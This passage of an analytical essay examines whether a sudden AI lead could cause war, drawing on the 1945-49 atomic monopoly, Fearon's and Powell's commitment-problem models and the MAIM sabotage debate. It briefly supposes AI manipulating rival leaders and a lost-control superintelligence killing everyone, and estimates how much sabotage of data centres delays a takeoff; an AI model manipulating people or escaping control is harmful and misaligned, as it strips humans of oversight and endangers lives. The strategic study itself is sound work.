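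The leading state could also make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, until the rival had given up a great deal. The danger is that nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear war, since this may depend on a leader's pride or fear of being overthrown. AI that could predict or manipulate the rival's leaders would reduce that danger. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects AI persuasion to work well on an ordinary person, but less well on leaders with their own AI advisers. Fearon considers large-scale mind control fanciful, but admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about it if it became possible.

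### What belief alone could do

A state may change its nuclear forces because it believes they are vulnerable, even if they are not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

Russia has already reacted to a threat that was mostly in the future. American missile defences could not stop a large Russian attack, and still can't. Yet Fearon reports that these defences, and the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, seem to have contributed to Russia's development of new delivery systems, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

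Besides building more weapons, a worried government might make its existing ones quicker to use. It could rely more on launch on warning, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or install an automatic system like Perimeter. Goldstein and Salib expect such measures to make an accidental or unauthorised launch considerably more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of experts, adds that a state might feel compelled to use its weapons before an attacker with AI could find and destroy them. Shanahan worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that reliable tracking of submarines would erode the confidence in retaliation that lets a government wait.

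Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. States that plan to launch on warning have already had several false alarms. A government that expected to lose most of its missiles within minutes would have less time to recognise the next false alarm.

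## What happened when one state alone had the atomic bomb?

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no other country could use them to deter it. This period is the closest precedent for one state getting a decisive technology first. Katja Grace suggests that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the early bomb. It didn't, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by August 1949.

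### How strong was the monopoly?

The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official size of the arsenal, based on available records. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Total explosive power, official (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
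| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Even the official count may overstate how usable the early arsenal was. In spring 1947 the arsenal probably consisted of enough parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

The military also had trouble delivering the bombs. In *Tempting Fate*, a book on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, Avey reports that only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb between 1946 and mid-1948. They needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare only two bombs per day, so all 50 would have taken 25 days. Late that year General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, and ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target, and the typical miss was about three kilometres,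 too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the Western allies could muster about ten in Europe in March 1949. In November 1948 Truman approved a paper estimating that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. The historian Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that a military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Under the war plan approved that December, the allies would retreat to Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, and then fight their way back into Europe, much as they had in 1944 and 1945.

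The Soviet army thus provided some of the deterrence that the threat of nuclear retaliation provides today. Although it couldn't reach American cities, it could overrun Western Europe.

Very few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that the public couldn't tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Soviet leaders may have been better informed. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey quotes, concludes that their spies supplied accurate information, including the number of bombs.

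### What did the Soviet Union do?

Soviet spies collected information on the American and British bomb project during the war, but the Soviet Union's own effort was small. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria to run a crash programme. He told his scientists, "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us."

According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, Soviet scientists had help from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the Manhattan Project as part of the British team, and from an account of American methods that American scientists had published. The Soviet Union, though devastated by war, tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. The test came twenty months later than the Soviet government's target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

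Until then, Stalin had to avoid looking afraid. In September 1946 he said publicly that atomic bombs "are meant to frighten those with weak nerves". According to the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet general staff privately worried that the United States could use as few as 10 to 15 bombs against major cities and industrial centres. The Soviet government strengthened its air defences, especially around Moscow, and campaigned abroad against the use of nuclear weapons.

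Stalin also became harder to bargain with. American officials hoped the bomb would make him more willing to compromise when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Instead, Holloway writes, Stalin took a tough line because he feared concessions would look weak and invite more pressure.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, but on conditions that the Soviet Union would not accept. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how a board of consultants, guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. This authority, rather than national governments, would own and control the facilities and materials needed to make bombs. The proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, left out penalties for cheating to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

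Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added penalties to the plan before he presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took effect.

Gromyko replied five days later by proposing to ban nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Countries would have to destroy their bombs within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

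Much of the disagreement was about which side would take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its nuclear facilities and stop its project while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also objected that fair negotiations were impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting Baruch's plan.

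The Department of Energy's history says that neither side showed any sign of changing its position, though Soviet archives suggest that the Soviet position shifted a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

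On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote achieved very little, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. That is encouraging only if the support includes the main rival.

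Baruch's inflexibility didn't help. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with it. But softer terms would probably have failed too. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and he thought Stalin had expected Truman to keep America's.

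### The case for attacking first

The United States could also have tried to stop the Soviet project by force. A speaker in one public discussion of the Baruch Plan listed three options: do nothing, attack while nobody else had atomic weapons, or agree on international control. The speaker thought doing nothing was the most likely. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who set out the case for preventive war.

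The historian Marc Trachtenberg titled his article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954 *A "Wasting Asset"*, a good description of a lead that loses value as the other side catches up. If war is coming anyway, the state in the lead does better to fight early. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* sets out the case for using rudimentary atomic bombs to prevent a later war in which both sides would have hydrogen bombs. One hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 had more than three times the explosive power of its entire 1949 arsenal.

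The weak point in this case is the assumption that a later war was likely. A preventive attack in 1948 would have killed a vast number of people to avoid a war that never came. Nobody could have been sure of that at the time, but uncertainty is also a reason not to start a war. George Kennan, the American diplomat, thought Stalin would be much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem safer.

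Support for preventive war is hard to measure. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread and influenced American planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed strongly in not striking first. This moral aversion was probably the main reason the United States did not attack. There were also serious military obstacles, since the air force lacked detailed information on targets and the Soviet Union would likely have responded by invading Western Europe. Officials also overestimated how much time they had.

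A threat might have demanded less of the United States than an attack. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's book, notes that Quester also asks why the United States did not use threats to preserve its monopoly. According to Holloway, Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. A threat would have had to convince Stalin that the United States was willing to fight a war its own planners expected to be long and costly.

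The debate continued after the Soviet test, and *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows it to 1955. The American advantage in usable weapons was larger just after the monopoly ended than during it. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had only just begun to build an arsenal. Truman's advisers responded to the Soviet test with NSC 68, a paper that called for a rapid build-up of American forces.

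Stalin seems to have taken the danger seriously. After the Soviet test, he said that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the United States might have "tested" one of its own on the Soviet Union.

### What did the monopoly achieve?

Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support, and the troops left by May. Later that year the Soviet Union dropped its demand to revise the treaty on the Turkish Straits after Turkey refused with American and British backing. Stalin had also given up his request for an occupation zone in Japan. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious in these cases, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

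The bomb had much less effect in Eastern Europe, where Soviet forces were already in control. In 1947 the Soviet Union kept its satellites there out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. Pushing the Soviet Union out would have required the United States to risk a major war, and was a much harder task than discouraging a new Soviet advance.

The biggest confrontation was over Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes from western Germany to the city, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but Avey points out that Soviet forces barely interfered with the airlift that supplied the city, and that Soviet officials even helped manage the air routes. The Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what it wanted.

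During the crisis Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe that could not carry atomic bombs, though other B-29s could. Holloway regards the deployment as the most overt use of the bomb in American diplomacy in these years. Avey doubts that it made much difference, because the Soviet Union probably knew the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs and already expected American nuclear attacks if war broke out.

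Historians disagree about the monopoly's overall effect. Some think it encouraged Stalin to take risks, while others think it hardly influenced him except by making him want a bomb. Holloway argues that it made him more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise. Avey agrees, and this view fits the record best because it explains Soviet stubbornness in London and restraint over Berlin. But Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

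Holloway thinks the monopoly also gave Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. This was a considerable benefit, but far less than the power to dictate terms to a rival.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Having atomic bombs does not make it easier to invent better ones. The Soviet Union needed only to reach roughly the level that the United States had reached in 1945, and the growing American stockpile did not raise that level. A leader whose AI does AI research could keep raising the level its rivals must reach. The United States took four years to go from two bombs to 170, so a leader that could build usable weapons much faster might get more from a short monopoly than Truman did.

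The bomb was also a government weapon from the start, and Truman kept the arsenal out of military hands in peacetime. Companies develop AI mainly for civilian customers, so it is harder to keep secret. An AI agreement like the Baruch Plan would also be harder to enforce. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

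In 1948 a preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have put Western Europe at risk, but the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States, China and Russia all have them now, so if one of them attacked another to stop its AI programme, it would put its own cities at risk.

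## Why might a sudden shift in power lead to war?

With cities at risk, both sides would seem to do better with a deal than with a war, which destroys some of what they could have divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville, in a war. If Strongland takes about 80% of whatever is in dispute and leaves Weakville the rest, both do better than they would by fighting. The essay still argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because states can't commit to keeping such deals.

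A sudden shift in power can lead to war because of a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will gain later. Suppose the leader expects an AI breakthrough in autumn, and in spring it promises to keep sharing trade, territory and influence on the present terms. Once it has the new AI, it can demand better terms, and the rival, by then too weak to fight, will accept them. No court or police force can hold the leader to its promise. Both governments can foresee this in spring, when the rival still has a reasonable chance of winning a war, so the rival may choose to fight then.

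Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rival may go to war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think the leader is greedy or dishonest. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven a hard bargain if it had come to dominate the oil market.

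### Fearon's condition

In each period of Fearon's model, say a year, two states divide a stake worth 1. The leader demands a share, and the rival either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. The leader's chance of winning is $p_1$ if they fight this year and $p_2$ if they fight in any later year. A gain next year is worth $d$ times as much as the same gain now, so the stake is worth $1/(1-d)$ in total. War reduces the rival's payoff once, by $c$.

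If the rival fights now, it can expect

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-d} - c$$

If it waits, the leader will demand as much as it can next year without provoking a war, which is a share of $p_2 + c(1-d)$. To keep the peace this year, the most the leader can do is give the rival the whole of this year's stake. Waiting is therefore worth at most

$$1 + \frac{d\,(1 - p_2 - c(1-d))}{1-d}$$

The rival does better by attacking when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

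$$d\,p_2 - p_1 > c(1-d)^2$$

If $d = 0.9$, the stake is worth 10 in total, and with $p_1 = 0.5$, attacking now yields $5 - c$. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.55, the left side is $-0.005$, so the rival never attacks, even if $c = 0$.

If the chance rises to 0.95, the left side is 0.355. Read literally, the condition means the rival attacks at any cost below 35.5, more than three times everything at stake. The threshold is this high because the algebra lets the leader demand more than the whole stake, leaving the rival with less than nothing. If peace after the shift can't be worth less than zero to the rival, then a rival with a war cost of 0.5 or more expects a payoff of only 1 from waiting, which is this year's stake. It attacks if $5 - c > 1$, or $c < 4$. A rival with a war cost below 0.5 also attacks.

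| Leader's chance of winning after the shift | Rival attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | Never attacks |
| 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 0.58 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 |

The threshold climbs steeply because the losses the rival would suffer in a war hurt it in two ways. They make attacking now less worthwhile, and they let the leader demand more later. If war would cause the rival losses equal to three times the yearly stake, a leader with only a 60% chance of winning can take 90% of the stake each year.

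The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war still rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but by 0.05 a year over nine years. The rival never attacks, because the loss it expects over the next year is always too small to justify a war. The same rise in a single year would have caused a war, because the two sides could not have adjusted their bargain in time.

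### What nuclear costs do to the calculation

A nuclear war would probably cause losses far greater than 4 out of 10. If the losses were 10, an attack would be worth $-5$, and the rival would do better to surrender everything. But the limit of 4 assumes that the worst possible peace is worth zero. Patell and Guest warn that a government might risk nuclear war if it thought the leader's AI threatened the country's survival. For such a government, peace could be worth less than zero, and it could accept losses well above 4.

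Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats the cost differently. War destroys a fraction $D$ of the stake in every later year, which suits ruined cities and industry better than a one-off payment. In his version the declining state makes the offers, so the problem doesn't depend on letting the leader dictate terms. If the leader's chance of winning will rise by $s$ and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the rival attacks when

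$$s(1-D) > D$$

If war would destroy 10% of the stake, the rival gains by attacking first when it expects the leading state's chance of winning to rise by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy 20%, the expected rise must be more than 25 points. From even odds, the chance can rise by at most 50 points, so a war that would destroy more than a third of the stake is never worth starting. A full nuclear exchange would destroy far more than that. The commitment problem is therefore more dangerous between nuclear powers if the rival thinks it can attack without causing such an exchange.

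Powell traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a shift in power within one period that is larger than what the states save by not fighting. This can happen, for instance, when states bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the gain to press for more.

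Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory. They never fight as long as each small concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. If conceding a particular piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, makes the odds jump, war can follow. An AI equivalent might be a deal on chips that lets the leader cross the threshold at which AI takes over AI research. But Powell shows that a small jump is not enough when war does lasting damage. The jump has to be about as large as the rise his condition requires, which is 11 points if war destroys 10% of the stake.

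A large advantage in striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose each side would have a 60% chance of winning if it attacked first and a 40% chance if it waited to be attacked. Each would then accept peace only if it got at least 60% of what is in dispute, minus its own cost of war. If the two costs add up to less than 20% of what is in dispute, no division satisfies both sides. AI might create this problem by making surprise cyberattacks very effective. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but the same armies had been at peace for years.

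### When the rival can't see the shift coming

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than from economic growth. A state can choose not to make such an investment, and if its rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making it and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to finish in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

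The numbers above can show how much evidence the rival needs. Suppose it normally gets half the stake, worth 5 in total. If the leader has a secret project, the rival gets its half this year and nothing afterwards, worth 0.5. When the rival puts the chance of a secret project at $q$, waiting is worth $5 - 4.5q$ and attacking is worth $5 - c$. It attacks if

$$q > \frac{c}{4.5}$$

If a state would lose 3 units by going to war, it needs to be at least 67% sure that its rival has such a project before it attacks. If it would lose only 1, being 22% sure is enough, and most of the states it attacked at that threshold would turn out to have no such project. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it suspected Iraq had weapons programmes, and afterwards found no active ones.

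AI does not fit the distinction between investment and growth well. Companies build it mainly to sell, so a rival could deter the leading state from building it only with a threat that outweighed the commercial gains as well as the military ones. The leading state might also be unable to stop its companies in time. If so, openness would let the rival see a shift that nobody was going to prevent. Powell argues that something like this happened in the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted, because it concluded that it could not satisfy him.

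The timing of an attack depends on what the rival can observe. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a nuclear weapon while another cannot fully observe its progress. Unless they reach a deal, the second state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme makes progress and when the second state finds out. The outcomes include weapons acquired before the other state notices, crises over suspected progress and possibly wars fought by mistake.

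Waiting is sensible if the last stage takes long enough for a rival to notice it. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the first doubling took four months and the next three took three and a half months in total. A rival that needed four months to detect the change, confirm it and prepare an attack would be too late. It would have to attack earlier, when its evidence was weaker, or accept the risk of surprise. A very fast takeoff could therefore lead to an attack long before anyone had a decisive system, or give the rival no chance to attack.

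Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that when one side already has a technology, such a war is more likely if the shift in power would be large, likely and durable. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one has a better chance of getting it first. A lead in AI that rivals could close within a few months would therefore be less dangerous than one that grew, as leads do in most of Sytsma's simulations.

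Bas and Coe also find that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but it must also offer more to the state running the programme. A state that expects generous late terms will refuse an early deal. With AI, waiting for a late deal would be risky because the late stage might last only weeks.

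### How often has feared decline led to war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued more broadly in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that expects a steep decline.

The First World War is the central, though disputed, example of a shift in power leading to war. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep growing. Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the internal stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, without attacking either Germany or Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but there was no point in proposing it because clearly no one could have enforced the promise.

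Copeland thinks German leaders deliberately brought about a major war. Fearon finds that hard to argue, because those leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war, but that other causes also contributed. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that such fears are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

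To estimate how often fear of decline leads to war, we would have to count the cases that stayed peaceful as well as the wars. The peaceful cases are harder to find because historians write less about them. After 1945, for example, the United States expected to lose its atomic monopoly but did not attack the Soviet Union.

In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower accepted that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require the country to "initiate war at the most propitious moment", though he never ordered an attack. Powell treats the cost of permanent defence as a separate reason for war, because attacking can look cheaper. A rival that had to keep rebuilding its nuclear deterrent against steadily improving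 AI would face a similar open-ended cost.

On balance, the record supports Levy's more modest claim better than Taylor's. Copeland's pattern also fits AI imperfectly, because his typical attacker is a dominant power, while the state most worried about an American breakthrough would be a weaker rival. Patell and Guest note that writers on AI differ dramatically over how likely a preventive war is. They place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and work by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

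### Assumptions that an AI takeoff strains

Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows how a war can be bad for a country and good for the people who run it. Suppose a country holds half of a disputed stake and has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of it. War would leave the country with 40% on average, so peace is better for it. But suppose also that the ruling faction takes 80% of the country's share while in power and 20% when out of power, and that its chance of staying in power is 50% in peacetime and 95% after a victory. Peace is then worth 25% of the stake to the faction, while war is worth about 31%. To make peace as attractive to the faction as war, the other state would have to let the country have nearly 62% of the stake, but it would rather fight than concede more than 60%.

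A government that expected to fall if it accepted humiliating terms from an AI leader would be in a similar position. The leading state also has more than one decision-maker. Whether the United States keeps a promise about how it will use superintelligence depends on later presidents, and perhaps on the companies that build it.

The model also assumes that both sides know the odds. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war over AI, each believing it had a good chance of winning. One might not know that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 90% and the rival puts its own at 50%, the estimates add up to 140%, so the two sides' combined losses from fighting would have to exceed 40% of the stake before any deal could satisfy both.

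Japan and Russia disagreed about their chances of winning before they went to war in 1904. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders felt almost sure of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a secret lead in AI would have the same difficulty. If it demonstrated a new cyberweapon, its rival could fix the flaws that the weapon exploits.

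A crisis might not correct the mistake either. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as evidence that its forces were stronger than they had thought.

Finally, leaders have to believe the shift is coming. A rival may have all three doubts that Patell and Guest raise: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it against the rival. If the rival gives the first a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others a 50% chance if the one before it is true, it would put the chance of the full threat at 12.5%. That is below the 22% at which a rival with a war cost of 1 would attack.

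But the third doubt is less reassuring than the other two, because in Fearon's account even a leading state that doesn't want to conquer anyone will bargain harder once it is stronger. If the rival drops that doubt from its calculation, the chance of a bad peace rises to 25% and the rival attacks.

These calculations all assume that a victory permanently settles the dispute, but destroying some data centres might only delay the leader. Suppose the rival would otherwise get half the stake this year and nothing afterwards, and a raid lets it keep its half for two more years. The raid is worth about 0.86 out of 10 to the rival, so it makes sense only if the rival's losses from it, including the risk of starting a larger war, are smaller than that.

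## Could a rival stop the leader by sabotage or attack?

The threat of sabotage or attack might be enough to make the leader hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into dominance. A leader that kept control of a superintelligence could subdue everyone else, and a leader that lost control of one might get everyone killed. Other states would fear for their survival either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would not start such a project.

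The attacks they have in mind start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the leader chances to back down. It also lets the rival find out whether milder measures are enough, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

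Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already heading towards a crude form of MAIM. They want governments to make it safer by discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics and add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

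The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD work, such as unmistakable attacks and near-certain retaliation, and conclude that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. The methods are comparable, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

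For MAIM to work, a rival has to notice the dangerous project in time, delay it long enough to matter, make the leader believe the threat, and avoid starting a larger war.

### Would the rival notice in time?

Satellites can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to do AI research. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes several other obstacles to monitoring. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data matter too. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it. The work is spread across many companies, some with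 several sites. A spy who can measure the leader's progress may also be able to steal the technology, so the leader has good reason to treat monitoring as a hostile act.

Arnold worries that a state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that a superintelligence project was under way and sabotage it, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China was far ahead. A government could encourage the second mistake by feeding rivals false information that made its own programme look slow.

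Access to American AI laboratories is probably not China's main difficulty at the moment. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney expects China to follow American work closely. According to Arnold, American spies may have a harder job inside Chinese laboratories, although Chinese companies publish many of their models.

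But a spy who reads every document in a laboratory still has to work out what the next model will do. MIRI's critique notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can extend a model's abilities considerably after its main training. Officials also have to take the danger seriously. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government might therefore have excellent information about an American takeoff and not be alarmed by it.

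Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a good reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, though it doesn't help a government that has threatened to attack at a certain point and can't tell whether its rival has reached it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more optimistic about inspections, and suggests that a rival could use the threat of sabotage to demand access to the leader's projects. Abecassis calls this circular, because the rival can't credibly threaten to punish work it can't see, and it can't see the work until the threat has succeeded. The rival could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ones unrelated to AI, but that would be close to threatening war.

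### What would trigger an attack?

Hendrycks's example of a red line, a point past which a state should expect sabotage, is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja think the recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. If the recursion took only days or weeks, a rival would have almost no time to respond. A leader could also approach the line so gradually that no single step justified an attack. A Chinese official who watched the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude climb to 26% by August 2026 would have had trouble deciding in which month to act, and probably still would at 60% or 80%.

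According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a threat can work without saying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot.

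These examples are evidence that vague threats can deter. But a country can easily avoid attacking the American power grid while going about its normal business. AI companies automate their own research as part of their normal business, and each has competitors at home doing the same. They could drift across a vague line without anyone in government deciding to cross it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. A chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. Such a rule would also delay much useful AI, which Abecassis accepts because he wants to prevent advanced AI development rather than police its last stage. His proposal resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

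### How much delay could sabotage buy?

A rival's options range from cyberattacks and covert physical sabotage to killing researchers, missile strikes and nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the milder options would stop a determined leader, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Software is even easier to restore, since a laboratory that finds a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy.

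The earlier equation for AI-run research gives a rough idea of how much hardware an attacker would have to destroy. It makes the speed of progress proportional to $C^{\lambda}$, where $C$ is computing power and $\lambda$ reflects duplicated work. If a takeoff would normally last six months, and the leader loses some of its chips at the start and can't replace them, it lasts this long instead:

| Share of chips destroyed | No duplication ($\lambda = 1$) | Much duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
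|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6.7 months | 6.4 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 19 months |

The 11% in the top row comes from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. An attack that affected the same share of the leader's AI chips would delay the leader by about three weeks at most. To cause a six-month delay, the rival would have to destroy between half and three-quarters of the chips.

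Analysts disagree about whether a rival could stop the leader without nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could, because each would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He is summarising *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary he wrote with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that a leader trying to protect itself against all this would lose time and money it needs for research.

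Both could be right about different kinds of leader. A project that depends on a few enormous sites is vulnerable, while one that can take over commercial data centres across the country is much less so. A leader whose first site had been attacked would have strong reason to spread its computing across more sites.

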